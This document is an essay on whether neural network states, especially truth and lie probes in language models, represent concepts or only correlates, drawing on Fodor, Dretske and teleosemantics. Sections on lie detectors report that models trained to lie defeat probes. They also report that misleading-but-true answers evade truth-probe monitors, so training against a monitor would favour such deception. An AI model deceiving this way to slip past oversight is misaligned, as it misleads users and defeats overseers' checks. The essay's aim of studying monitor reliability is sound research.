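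Newer results on negation are more favourable to probes. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed a classifier that allows for negation and gets 94 per cent of simple statements right. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained simple probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The probes did no better than chance (0.5) on any topic for Llama-2-7B, but beat it on all six for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes. However, a probe can beat chance and still rank many false statements above true ones, and they tested only one layer of each model.

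The choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind, but on negated statements, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. This closely resembles the invented example with horses and grass, where the probe was wrong in every case that separated the two concepts. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers also worked on negated statements.

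A natural explanation is that the early layers register whether the city and the country match, and that the model combines this with "not" only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found something similar when they compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that tracks truth whether or not the statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and the general one about 10 per cent. They were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated after that. Someone who tested only affirmative statements at layer 7 would have got an almost perfect score but identified the wrong concept.

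Negation is only one way to separate truth from its correlates. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on questions where the true answer disobeyed an instruction. For example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the activations for the true answer "(13)" with those for the false but correctly formatted "[11]". The earlier probes, apart from one that got true and false answers backwards on some other tests, had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the false answers as truer. Most of these probes had done well at detecting falsehoods when the model played characters such as a flat-earther. They seem to have relied heavily on whether an answer followed instructions, which usually goes with truth because developers train models to be honest and to follow instructions.

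### Ways to separate two concepts

A statement and its negation form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ as little as possible except in the concept of interest. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" share almost all their words but differ in truth. With photographs, a researcher could remove the horse from a picture and leave the field unchanged.

She could also build a test set in which the two concepts are uncorrelated. With 250 photographs in each cell of the table of horses and grass, a state that tracked grass perfectly would give a horse probe only 50 per cent accuracy. Balancing the *training* set can improve the probe itself. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on data that included questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly. Its AUROC on the bracket test was 1.000, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to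 break that correlation. A better sign is its AUROC of 0.976 when true and false answers both followed an instruction to play a character with false beliefs.

Both methods require someone to think of the rival concept, and each yes-or-no rival doubles the number of cells in a balanced test set. One concept and ten rivals need 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are rivals they didn't test. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for particular rivals, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the instruction to play a character.

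Researchers can run a transfer test, like the change of drawing style in the experiments with DINOv3, without listing the rival concepts. They only need new inputs where the accidental correlations are likely to be different. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this by scoring lie probes on types of lie that were not in the training data. A failure shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the rival concept. Even a probe that passes may be tracking a rival that goes with the concept in both the training data and the new inputs.

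Another option is to train the probe with more information about the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained some probes to predict which parts of a photograph the object occupied. Marking the grass around a horse as part of the horse then counts as a mistake, even if every horse in the collection is standing on grass. The pictures they generated from these horse probes had less grass and hay. This method requires an outline of the object in every training photograph, which isn't possible for concepts like truth.

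### Is the ambiguity harmless?

A defender of the co-variation view can reply that some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Suppose a monitor reads a state in a network and raises an alarm when a horse wanders onto a railway line. Whether the state represents a horse or attached horse parts makes no practical difference, because the alarm will be right in the same cases. This seems correct, and it explains why the ambiguity bothers philosophers more than engineers. But a theory of belief has to distinguish such contents, because people can believe that a triangle has equal sides without believing that it has equal angles, even though any triangle with one property has the other. A defender might add that a network's states need not have contents as fine-grained as human beliefs.

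Some researchers also tolerate correlations that can fail. Cooney (2026) compared several lie detectors for language models in *Did you lie?*, and a post about the work with the same title suggests that a detector could be a useful tool among others even if it only detects something correlated with lying. Whether this is right depends on how well the correlation holds up. When prompts told models to lie, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a typical accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. On models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50.

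Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested a case where two clearly identified concepts, lying and deception, do not always occur together. Using a truth probe to monitor a model for deception assumes that they do. But people can deceive by saying something true. Berger mentions a witness in an American court case who, when asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, answered that his company had once had one. This was true, but it concealed that he had also had personal accounts.

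Berger put together 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that was misleading but not false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He ran the answers through three language models and applied truth probes trained on single statements. The probes flagged 79 to 84 per cent of the lies, 47 to 57 per cent of the misleading answers and 18 to 28 per cent of the honest ones. When he trained the probes on questions together with their answers, they flagged 64 to 83 per cent of the misleading answers.

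For Llama, the probe trained on single statements caught 84 per cent of lies and 54 per cent of misleading answers. If 95 per cent of the deceptive replies that a monitor using this probe meets are lies, it will catch about 82 per cent of them all, and a test on similar replies would do little to show that lying and deception are different concepts. If the model deceives only by misleading, the same monitor will catch about 54 per cent. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off the monitor, training would favour misleading answers, which deceive without lying, because the monitor misses them more often than it misses lies.

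## Can a state that co-varies with a concept ever be wrong about it?

Horses and grass so often appear together that a state that co-varies with one tends to co-vary with the other, so either could be its content. Co-variation also allows the content to be an either/or combination, such as "a horse, or a cow at dusk". Such combinations are a more serious problem than grass, because if a state can have one as its content, it may never be wrong about anything.

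Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes the state in your brain from its target, the paper, and from its content, *cat*. You have made a mistake because the paper isn't a cat. A theory that gives the state a different content can therefore count the state as correct. The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, does this. The paper caused the state, so the state represents paper as well as cats, and it was right about the paper. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, so on this theory a state can never be wrong.

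### A horse, or a cow at dusk

An animal looks at 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a horse. Its state M occurs in all 100 of those scenes. M also occurs in ten scenes that contain a cow at dusk, when cows look much like horses. M doesn't occur in the other 890 scenes, although 190 of them contain a cow in daylight.

We would like to say that M means *horse* and was wrong ten times. But *horse or cow at dusk* fits M better:

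| | *Horse* | *Horse or cow at dusk* |
|---|---|---|
| How often it applies when M occurs | 100 of 110 (91%) | 110 of 110 (100%) |
| How often it and M agree, over all scenes | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Mutual information with M | 0.42 bits | 0.50 bits |

Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when you learn another. M can share at most 0.50 bits with anything in these scenes, because that is the total uncertainty about whether M occurs. So if a state's content is whatever it correlates with best, M means *horse or cow at dusk*. M was then right every time, because each of the ten cows was a cow at dusk.

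Any state likewise fits the set of situations in which it occurs perfectly, as the image classifier fit its set of pixel patterns, so it never occurs wrongly. *Covariance II* lists two problems for the view that a mental symbol stands for what reliably causes it: things other than cats sometimes cause the cat symbol, and some cats fail to cause it. Missed cases stop counting as errors in the same way. If M had failed to occur at five horses in fog, its best correlate would have been *horse outside fog, or cow at dusk*, and its absence in those five cases would have been correct too.

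Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) gave this difficulty its best-known form. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement). The problem arises even when no one makes an error. A question about Fido makes people think of dogs without any mistake, yet the simplest causal theory would give the thought a content like *dog, or question about Fido*.

### Excluding odd combinations

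Preferring a simpler content that fits nearly as well would not rule out *horse or cow at dusk* in a large enough sample, even if that concept seems artificial. We can test this by counting the bits needed to describe when M occurs. If the rule is "horse", the description must also list the ten exceptions among the 900 scenes without a horse, which takes about 76 bits. Adding "or a cow at dusk" to the rule probably takes fewer. Even if it took more, the longer rule would give the shorter description in a larger sample. In a million scenes with the same proportions, listing the exceptions takes about 79,000 bits, while the extra phrase takes no more than before.

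Robert Rupert's "Best Test Theory", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excludes the combination. It covers only terms for natural kinds, such as species, and holds that a state means the kind that triggers it most reliably. M responds to all 100 horses but only 10 of the 200 cows, so it means *horse*, and its responses to the ten cows are errors.

This gives the right answer here, but small changes to the case can make it give the wrong one. If M had missed one horse and responded to the only zebra the animal ever saw, zebras would have triggered M every time and horses only 99 per cent of the time, so M would have meant *zebra*. The encyclopedia gives the example of the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?", which might make a child think of pigs more reliably than real pigs do. The theory also doesn't help a researcher who probes for lies or for French text, since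 neither is a natural kind.

### Normal conditions

Kim's condition allows M to be wrong about the cows because it requires M to co-vary with its content only under normal conditions. Suppose 850 of the scenes are in daylight and include 80 of the horses, and 150 are at dusk and include the other 20 horses and the ten cows. In daylight, M occurs if and only if there is a horse. If daylight is normal and dusk isn't, M means *horse*, and it is wrong about the ten cows.

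We then need a reason to call daylight normal. If the reason is that M is accurate in daylight, we have already assumed what M means, and the method will confirm whichever meaning we assumed. If M means *horse*, its only errors are at dusk, so daylight is normal, and in daylight M co-varies perfectly with horses. If M means *horse or cow*, its errors are the 190 cows in daylight for which it doesn't occur, so dusk is normal, and at dusk M co-varies perfectly with the presence of a horse or a cow.

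Defining normal conditions by the reading on a light meter avoids this circle. But someone could just as easily choose low readings as high ones, and the readings themselves don't determine which choice is correct. Choosing the conditions the animal meets most often would select daylight here, but it would make M mean *horse or cow* for an animal active mainly at dusk. M's meaning could then change just because the animal became active later in the day, which would be surprising. The rule would also make it impossible for a state to be wrong in the conditions the animal usually meets.

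Other conditions are hard to describe without using notions like meaning. M might fail to occur because the animal is distracted, so normal conditions should exclude distraction. But being distracted means attending to the wrong thing, and attending to something is a way for a mind to be directed at the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example in discussing the background conditions in Dretske's theory.

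The problem is worse for language models. A researcher can specify a text's length, language and spelling without referring to its meaning. She would probably also want to exclude misleading texts, but no instrument can detect those the way a light meter detects poor lighting.

One could instead define normal conditions as those in which the animal's visual system can perform the function that evolution or learning gave it. The standard then comes from function rather than from co-variation alone.

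### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's strict notion of indication requires certainty. He gives the example of a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, so a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. But it isn't mistaken, just as smoke without a fire isn't mistaken.

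To allow for error, Dretske fixed a state's content by what the state carried information about while the animal was learning. Suppose our animal learned from 500 of the daylight scenes, 50 of which contained a horse, and M came to occur only at those 50. M then meant *horse*. It kept that meaning when the animal started going out at dusk, so M was wrong when it occurred at the cows.

Fodor's objection to Dretske's account was that there is no principled point at which learning ends. A child learning a word mixes correct and incorrect uses for a long time, and we may go on learning all our lives. Neural networks fit the account better in this respect, since developers know at which step they stopped training, and the weights stay fixed unless someone resumes training.

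Dretske's requirement of certainty is harder to meet. If the animal had seen one cow at dusk while learning, and M had occurred, a horse would have been present at 50 of M's 51 occurrences. That is 98 per cent, which isn't enough for M to carry the information that a horse is there, so M would never have come to mean *horse*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this requirement, because mistakes occur so readily afterwards. A network is even less likely to meet it, because its states at first respond more or less at random, and a large network often still makes errors on its training examples when training ends. We could lower the requirement to 98 per cent, but the meaning *horse or cow at dusk* would still fit the learning period perfectly.

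Fodor's other objection applies even if the learning period contained no errors. If a cow had appeared at dusk on the last day of learning, M would have occurred, just as it did the next week. So by the end of the learning period, M would already respond to both horses and cows at dusk, and it was only by chance that no such cow had come along. The theory can't settle what M means by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the animal about horses, because a theory of this kind is supposed to explain where intentions get their content.

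An image classifier trained on labelled photographs allows a slightly different answer. If a photograph of a cow at dusk had been in the training set, its label would have been "cow", and training would have adjusted the weights to make "horse" a less likely answer. A similar photograph of a horse would have made "horse" more likely. So training would have treated the two differently, even though M responded to both. However, this difference comes from labels that people wrote. An engineer may be happy with that, but it means that people are applying their own standard to the network. For a network that learns without labels, such as DINOv3, it is much less clear that training would have corrected the response to the cow.

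### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the observation that cows at dusk cause M only because horses do, and it doesn't pick out any special conditions or period. If horses didn't cause M, mistaking a cow for a horse wouldn't cause it either. But horses would still cause M if cows at dusk didn't, for example because the animal had better night vision.

Fodor turned this asymmetry into a theory. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, M means *horse* if

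1. it is a law that horses cause M;
2. anything else that causes M does so only because horses do, and horses would still cause M if it didn't;
3. this dependence holds at a given time, and isn't just a matter of history.

Fodor added the last condition to exclude cases like Pavlov's dog. Food made the dog salivate, and later a bell did too, but only because the dog had learned to associate the bell with food. This meets the first two conditions, yet salivation isn't a thought about food. It fails the third because, once the dog has learned to respond to the bell, it could go on doing so for a while even if food stopped making it salivate.

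The theory correctly classifies the ten cows as errors, and it would still do so if there were ten thousand. It also explains why questions about horses can cause M without being part of what M means.

The third condition matters for neural networks. If a classifier's training photographs had contained no horses, it would probably not have developed a horse state, and cows at dusk would not have triggered one. But this is a fact about the network's history, and only how the connections depend on each other now counts. A researcher can test that current dependence directly by changing the network's inputs or weights.

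Suppose M receives its input from a neuron in an earlier layer that responds to horse-like outlines. Horses and cows at dusk trigger this neuron, but cows in daylight don't. If the researcher cuts the connection between the neuron and M, neither horses nor cows cause M any more. If she instead edits the photographs so that horses no longer have that outline, horses stop causing M, but cows at dusk still cause it. So the cows' effect on M doesn't depend on the horses' effect, because both depend on the outline. By Fodor's conditions, M means *horse-like outline*, and since a cow at dusk has such an outline, M isn't wrong about it.

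Fodor discussed this problem for images on the retina. An animal can recognise a horse by many different images and sounds, so removing one of these routes leaves the others in place. There may then be no single connection on which all the others depend, and if there isn't, the theory gives M no content.

Another objection, from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that electrodes in the brain could cause a state like M whether or not horses do. This is even easier in a network, where a researcher can set M's values directly. Things that look the same also pose a problem. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from causing a person's "jade" state would have stopped the other too, so neither depended on the other asymmetrically. A frog that lived among both Kim's flies and his schmies would be in the same position.

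Finally, Fodor has to explain why the cows' effect on M depends on the horses' effect without appealing to what M means, because he uses that dependence to explain what M means. This rules out the obvious explanation, that M means *horse* and the animal mistakes cows for horses.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers haven't agreed on a way to separate the right causes from the wrong ones without relying on meaning. They also disagree about how bad this is. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, who took it as accepted there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author had always thought that Dretske, Fodor and others made important progress.

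### Could a state always be wrong?

Accounts that appeal to normal conditions or to a learning period both use cases in which the state is right to fix what it means elsewhere. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that a state might instead be wrong every time. For example, objects may not have the kind of colours we seem to see. If so, our experience of a ripe tomato as red would be mistaken in the same way whenever we looked at one, even in perfect light and with healthy eyes.

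The experience would still co-vary with something, probably the way the tomato's surface reflects light. A co-variation theory would then take this to be the content of the experience and count the experience as accurate. If Mendelovici is right that the experience could be mistaken, the theory gives it the wrong content. A simpler example from the same debate is a state that means *intrinsically heavy*. No object is heavy in itself, because weight depends on gravity. But someone in this state might reasonably conclude that a rock hard to lift on Earth would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. The content *intrinsically heavy* explains this mistake much better than *has a large mass* would.

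One can resist the colour example by holding that seeing red is just representing a way of reflecting light, so there is no error. The rock example is harder to dismiss because the reason for assigning the mistaken content comes from what the person goes on to infer and doesn't depend on how experience seems. Co-variation with the input leaves out those inferences.

### Three explanations for a probe's error

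Now suppose the 1,000 scenes are photographs, and a researcher trains a linear probe for horses on a network's activations. The probe flags all 100 horses and the ten cows at dusk, so its accuracy is 99 per cent. If the labels are correct, the ten disagreements have three possible explanations.

The error may come from the probe. The layer might have a direction that responds only to horses, but because the probe's training photographs were all in daylight, training produced a direction that also responds to dark shapes with four legs. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* calls this mismeasurement and gives the example of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for meaningful directions without using labels. If the direction it finds for cats also responds to raccoons, the model's own cat detector may respond to raccoons, or the response may be a side effect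 of how the tool works.

The network may also have misclassified the cows in the photographs as horses. In that case the probe correctly detected a horse state, and the state itself was wrong.

Or the state may be about something else, such as large animals with a horse-like outline. Then neither the probe nor the network made a mistake, and the researcher compared them with the wrong labels. Another commenter on the post generally favours this explanation, and thinks the researcher's mistake was to have a label for real horses but none for things that look like a horse at night. This may often be true, but if we can widen the labels whenever a state doesn't match them, we will never find an error, which is the disjunction problem again.

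All three explanations predict the same 110 flagged photographs and the same 99 per cent, so more photographs of the same kind would not help us choose between them.

Other evidence can help test the first explanation. The researcher could train a new probe on the same layer, using photographs that include other cows at dusk. If it classifies the ten cows correctly, the layer did contain the information, and the first probe probably missed it. She could also look at the network's final answers. If the network calls the ten cows horses, the first explanation becomes less likely. If it calls them cows, the probe may have misread the layer, or a later layer may have corrected an earlier error. The commenter who wrote about mismeasurement also points out that a detector in one layer can be unreliable even when the model as a whole is reliable.

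It is harder to tell whether the state was wrong or was about something else. A network could recognise horses perfectly using states that each respond to a mixture of things. For example, one state might occur for horses and for cows at dusk, and another for horses and for submarines. If the next layer answers "horse" only when both occur, it will always be right. The first state's response to cows then causes no errors, and it would be strange to call it a mistake. Yet a probe that found only this state would score the same as one that found a real horse detector that mistakes cows for horses at dusk.

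### What the network goes on to predict

The speakers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve, argue that looking for correlations in a trained network doesn't address misrepresentation. Steve considers an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. We call this an error because we want the classifier to identify cats. He compares it to a sentence in Wikipedia that is false only because of how people understand it. Philosophers were looking for states that could be wrong by their own standards, without anyone interpreting them. The speakers suggest that function might supply such a standard.

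One of the comments proposes instead that *horse* and *horse or cow at night* are only labels, neither right nor wrong in themselves, and that they differ in the predictions someone would make from them. On this view, if you see a shape in a dark field and expect a torch to reveal either a horse or a cow, your state means something like *horse or cow at night*, and finding a cow doesn't prove you wrong. You have made a mistake if you confidently expected a horse.

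This makes the difference measurable, at least for a network that makes predictions. Suppose a video model has a state like M, and at dusk M occurs for 20 horses and ten cows. The model must predict which animal will appear when someone switches on a light. If it gives horses a probability of 2/3 each time, its average penalty, calculated in the same way as for a probe, is 0.64. No fixed probability would do better, so we have no reason to think that the model has mistaken the cows for horses. If it gives horses a probability of 0.99, its average penalty is 1.54. M occurs in the same 30 scenes in both cases, so its co-variation with horses and cows is the same, and only the model's predictions differ.

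The proposal also covers errors that nobody discovers. If the cow leaves before anyone turns on a light, we can still ask what the model would have predicted. The proposal doesn't require a list of normal conditions either, because a prediction can be wrong under any lighting conditions.

But the predictions also need content. Something has to make the model's output a prediction of a horse, rather than of *a horse, or a cow that someone has just lit up*. If we can only tell which it is by looking at what the output correlates with, the disjunction problem returns. A video model may avoid this problem, because its output is a set of pixel values that we can compare directly with the pixels of the next frame, whatever anyone takes the output to mean. We still need a reason to say the output should match the next frame, and the most likely one is that training rewarded the model for matching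 it.

For a language model, this standard may be too narrow. Its predictions are about text, and text is often false. If the model reads the start of a flat-earther's essay and predicts "flat" after "the earth is", it is probably right about the next word. Steve makes a similar point, that a language model's false statements may be good predictions of the next word. To show that the model is wrong about the shape of the earth, we would need to find another prediction that fails because of that error, such as its answer to a question about how to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney.

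## Can training give a state the function of indicating a concept?

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Teleosemantics explains error in a similar way. In its simplest version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it is wrong when it occurs without that thing. This amends Kim's indicator account by counting only the co-variation that explains why the state exists or why it has the effects it has.

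Most of these philosophers think a body part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping is a side effect. A function of this kind doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. We can also use it to distinguish between two things that always occur together, which we can't do with co-variation alone.

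### Recruited indicators and consumers

In Dretske's earlier theory, the information a state carried while the animal was learning determined the state's content. In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also required that information to explain how the state came to affect behaviour. Roughly, a state represents horses if it indicated horses and learning made it cause some movement for that reason.

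Suppose an animal's internal state M occurs when a horse is near, and after a few painful kicks M starts making the animal back away. M causes this movement because it indicated horses, so it has the function of indicating them. If M later occurs when a cow walks past at dusk, it misrepresents the cow as a horse. Another state that indicated horses just as reliably during the same period lacks this function unless it also came to affect behaviour because it indicated horses.

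The philosopher Ruth Millikan instead explains a state's meaning by looking at its consumers, the systems that use it to do their own jobs. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. In the past, diving helped them only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. The same reasoning applies inside a single animal. A frog's visual state triggers its tongue to strike, and striking fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. So on Millikan's theory, the state means that food is there.

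This theory doesn't require the state to be reliable. Suppose only one in ten beaver tail slaps accompanies a real threat, and getting caught harms a beaver as much as a hundred unnecessary dives. Ignoring ten slaps then does as much harm as a hundred dives, while responding to all of them takes only ten. The slap can therefore mean danger even though it is usually a false alarm. A model's state could represent horses for the same reason, even if horses are so rare that most of its activations are false alarms.

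### How gradient descent recruits a state

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network has to report whether a photograph shows a horse. One of its states has the value a, and the network's score for "horse" is u × a, where the weight u determines how much the state affects the answer. The network turns this score into a probability p, as a probe does, and the loss is the average penalty over the training photographs. The rule for changing u is then

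new u = old u + η × average of (y − p) × a,

where y is 1 for a photograph labelled "horse" and 0 for any other, and η sets the size of the step.

Let half the photographs show horses, and let u start at 0, so that p is 0.5 for every photograph. With the network's random weights, a happens to average 0.6 for horses and 0.4 for everything else. Then (y − p) × a averages 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for horses and −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20 for the other photographs. The overall average is 0.05, so with η = 1, u rises from 0 to 0.05. If a had averaged 0.5 for both groups, u would have stayed at 0.

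At this first step, the average equals the covariance between the state and the label, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Training therefore gives the state influence over the answer in proportion to this covariance.

The weights leading into the state change next. Because u is now positive, a higher a makes "horse" more probable, so training raises a for horses and lowers it for other photographs. Suppose an earlier neuron averages 0.8 for horses and 0.2 for the rest. In the simplest case, the weight connecting it to the state grows by about 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 at the next step. Over thousands of steps, the state distinguishes horses more sharply and the answer depends on it more.

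This closely matches Dretske's description of recruitment. The state came to affect the answer because it co-varied with horses. A state in an untrained network can also co-vary with horses, but that co-variation doesn't explain why the state exists or has the effects it does.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use this similarity to argue that language models can meet teleosemantic conditions on representation. They suggest that the function of a set of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in a direction that lowers the loss, but they don't think this matters, because evolution and gradient descent both provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. One could also object that gradient descent adjusts a single network instead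 of choosing among rivals. But teleosemantic theories often allow learning within one animal's lifetime to create functions, and that doesn't require a population of rivals either.

Training selects weights, but the states that might represent horses are activations, which differ for every photograph. On Millikan's theory, a state can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. For example, the mechanism that changes an octopus's colours has the function of camouflaging the octopus, and each pattern the mechanism produces derives a function from it, even if no octopus has ever had that exact pattern. Similarly, an activation for a new photograph could derive its function from the weights that produced it.

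Teleosemantics also explains some of the odd results of probing. For example, the training data for Rane and colleagues' skin classifier included no microscope lenses, so training can't have given the classifier's melanoma state the function of indicating a lens, even if a probe could accurately detect a lens from that state.

### Evidence about function

To find out a state's function, a researcher needs to know about the network's training as well as its present activations. It helps to know when the state formed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, which places the numbers around a circle, and then discarded what it had memorised.

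If a probe for a number's place on the circle began to work only when the network started to get new sums right, that would suggest that the state formed as part of the general method. If the probe had worked just as well before training, the state might be a side effect of the architecture. But training can also make use of an existing state, as in the example where *a* averaged 0.6 for horses, so the researcher should also check whether the later layers came to depend on the state during training.

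The researcher could remove the information about horses from the state and measure the loss again. If the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the state is helping now, but a function depends on the past. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight that its ancestors' forelimbs had. Nobody can test a frog's ancestors this way, but developers can save copies of a network throughout its training, so the researcher could repeat the test on each copy to find out when the state began to lower the loss.

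She could still draw the wrong conclusion from the test. Removing the information about horses might also remove information about saddles, and that might be why the loss rose. Or the loss might hardly change because a second state carries the same information.

Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that tests like these don't show on their own that a state can be correct or incorrect. A theory of function has to supply the standard of correctness, and researchers can then look for errors. Suppose a state has the function of indicating whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. A researcher checks whether a probe reads the state as "plural". If it does, she changes only that state, to "singular". If the model now chooses a singular verb, that is some evidence that the state was wrong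 and caused the mistake.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Frogs snap at lead pellets as readily as at flies, if the pellets move in the right way. The frog's internal state misrepresents the pellet if it represents flies or food, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

According to Fodor, natural selection can't settle whether a state in the frog's brain has the function of indicating flies or small, dark, moving things. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, snapping at one was as good for them as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, so the heart was selected for pumping blood and not for the thumping sound it makes as a side effect. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this isn't enough here, because the state helped the frog's ancestors by responding to small, dark,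 moving things and thereby getting them food, and neither of these is a side effect of the other.

Different versions of teleosemantics therefore assign the state different contents. Millikan holds that it represents food, because the frog's prey-catching system needed food. Critics say this makes contents too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the state might have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around".

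Karen Neander argues that the state in a frog's visual system represents what the system has the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. The system never responded to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. The state can still be wrong on this view, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

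Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, thinks that the debate pays too much attention to pellets. The frog's ancestors must sometimes have snapped at other inedible things, so the choice is whether the state represents only the nourishing things that trigger it or anything that triggers it. That difference mattered to their survival. But he doesn't think we can choose the best English translation of the frog's signal without relying on a theory of content. He suggests judging such theories by how well they serve the sciences that use them. For example, chickens give an alarm call about birds of prey only when other chickens are near enough to benefit. Both conditions are normal when the call occurs, but biologists translate it only as "bird of prey".

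### Shortcuts that earn the same loss

The same problem arises if every training photograph of a horse also shows grass and no other training photograph shows grass. A state that responds to horses and a state that responds to grass can then have the same covariance with the label. When they do, training gives them the same influence over the answer, and a network could reach the same loss with either.

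Suppose training produces a state that responds to grass whether or not there is a horse. On Neander's approach, the state has the function of indicating grass, so it is right about an empty meadow, and the network goes wrong only when it answers "horse". On Millikan's approach, the state represents horses, because the later layers used it to give the label "horse" and this succeeded because a horse was there. The state is then wrong about the empty meadow. One could also argue that success depended on someone having labelled the photograph "horse", which would give the state a third content.

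Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to make answers like Millikan's look implausible. A mutation gives some kimu a state that responds to red. They enjoy red things, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or some flowers, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. The state spread because it led the kimu to places without snorf. Millikan accepts that it therefore represents the absence of snorf. But a kimu will walk up to a red flag planted among snorf, which suggests that the state represents red.

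Training data can sometimes settle whether a state has the function of indicating horses or grass. In the earlier table of 1,000 photographs, 50 had a horse or grass but not both. The covariance with the label is 0.25 for a state that tracks horses and 0.225 for one that tracks grass, so training initially recruits both to a similar extent. But a network that relied on grass alone could never reduce its loss below about 0.20, whereas tracking horses would allow a loss close to zero. Further training therefore favours the horse state, if the network can form one. Photographs with only one of the two can help to give a state its function if they are in the training set, but in the test set they can only help a researcher discover the function it already has.

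Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses a shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in the language model BERT. BERT's task was to classify whether one sentence followed from another, and its answers depended partly on whether the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "The horse chased the dog" follows from "The dog chased the horse". The rule worked on common test sets but failed on examples designed to break it. If one of BERT's internal states tracked shared words, then on Neander's approach it would have the function of indicating shared words, even though the developers wanted the model to track whether one sentence follows from the other.

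### Predicting text and tracking the world

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text, so its states might have the function of tracking text and not the world. Dretske discussed a similar problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down into mud without oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. One could say that the bacteria's magnets misrepresented where the oxygen was, or that they correctly represented the local magnetic field.

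To solve this problem, Dretske required that a system be able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could be the state's content. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete. For a network with fixed weights, the list is complete as soon as training ends.

Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the worry about text by arguing that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. A model that keeps track of how physical objects behave will be better at predicting a physics textbook. The overall goal of a process doesn't have to be the function of every part it produces. Natural selection favours reproduction, but the heart has the function of pumping blood.

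The strongest example is OthelloGPT, which was trained only on lists of moves. Legal moves depend on the position of the pieces, so tracking the board is a good way to predict them. Yetman reports that when researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of training, 99.98 per cent of the model's predicted moves were still legal across the full range of games, which memorising lists of moves couldn't explain.

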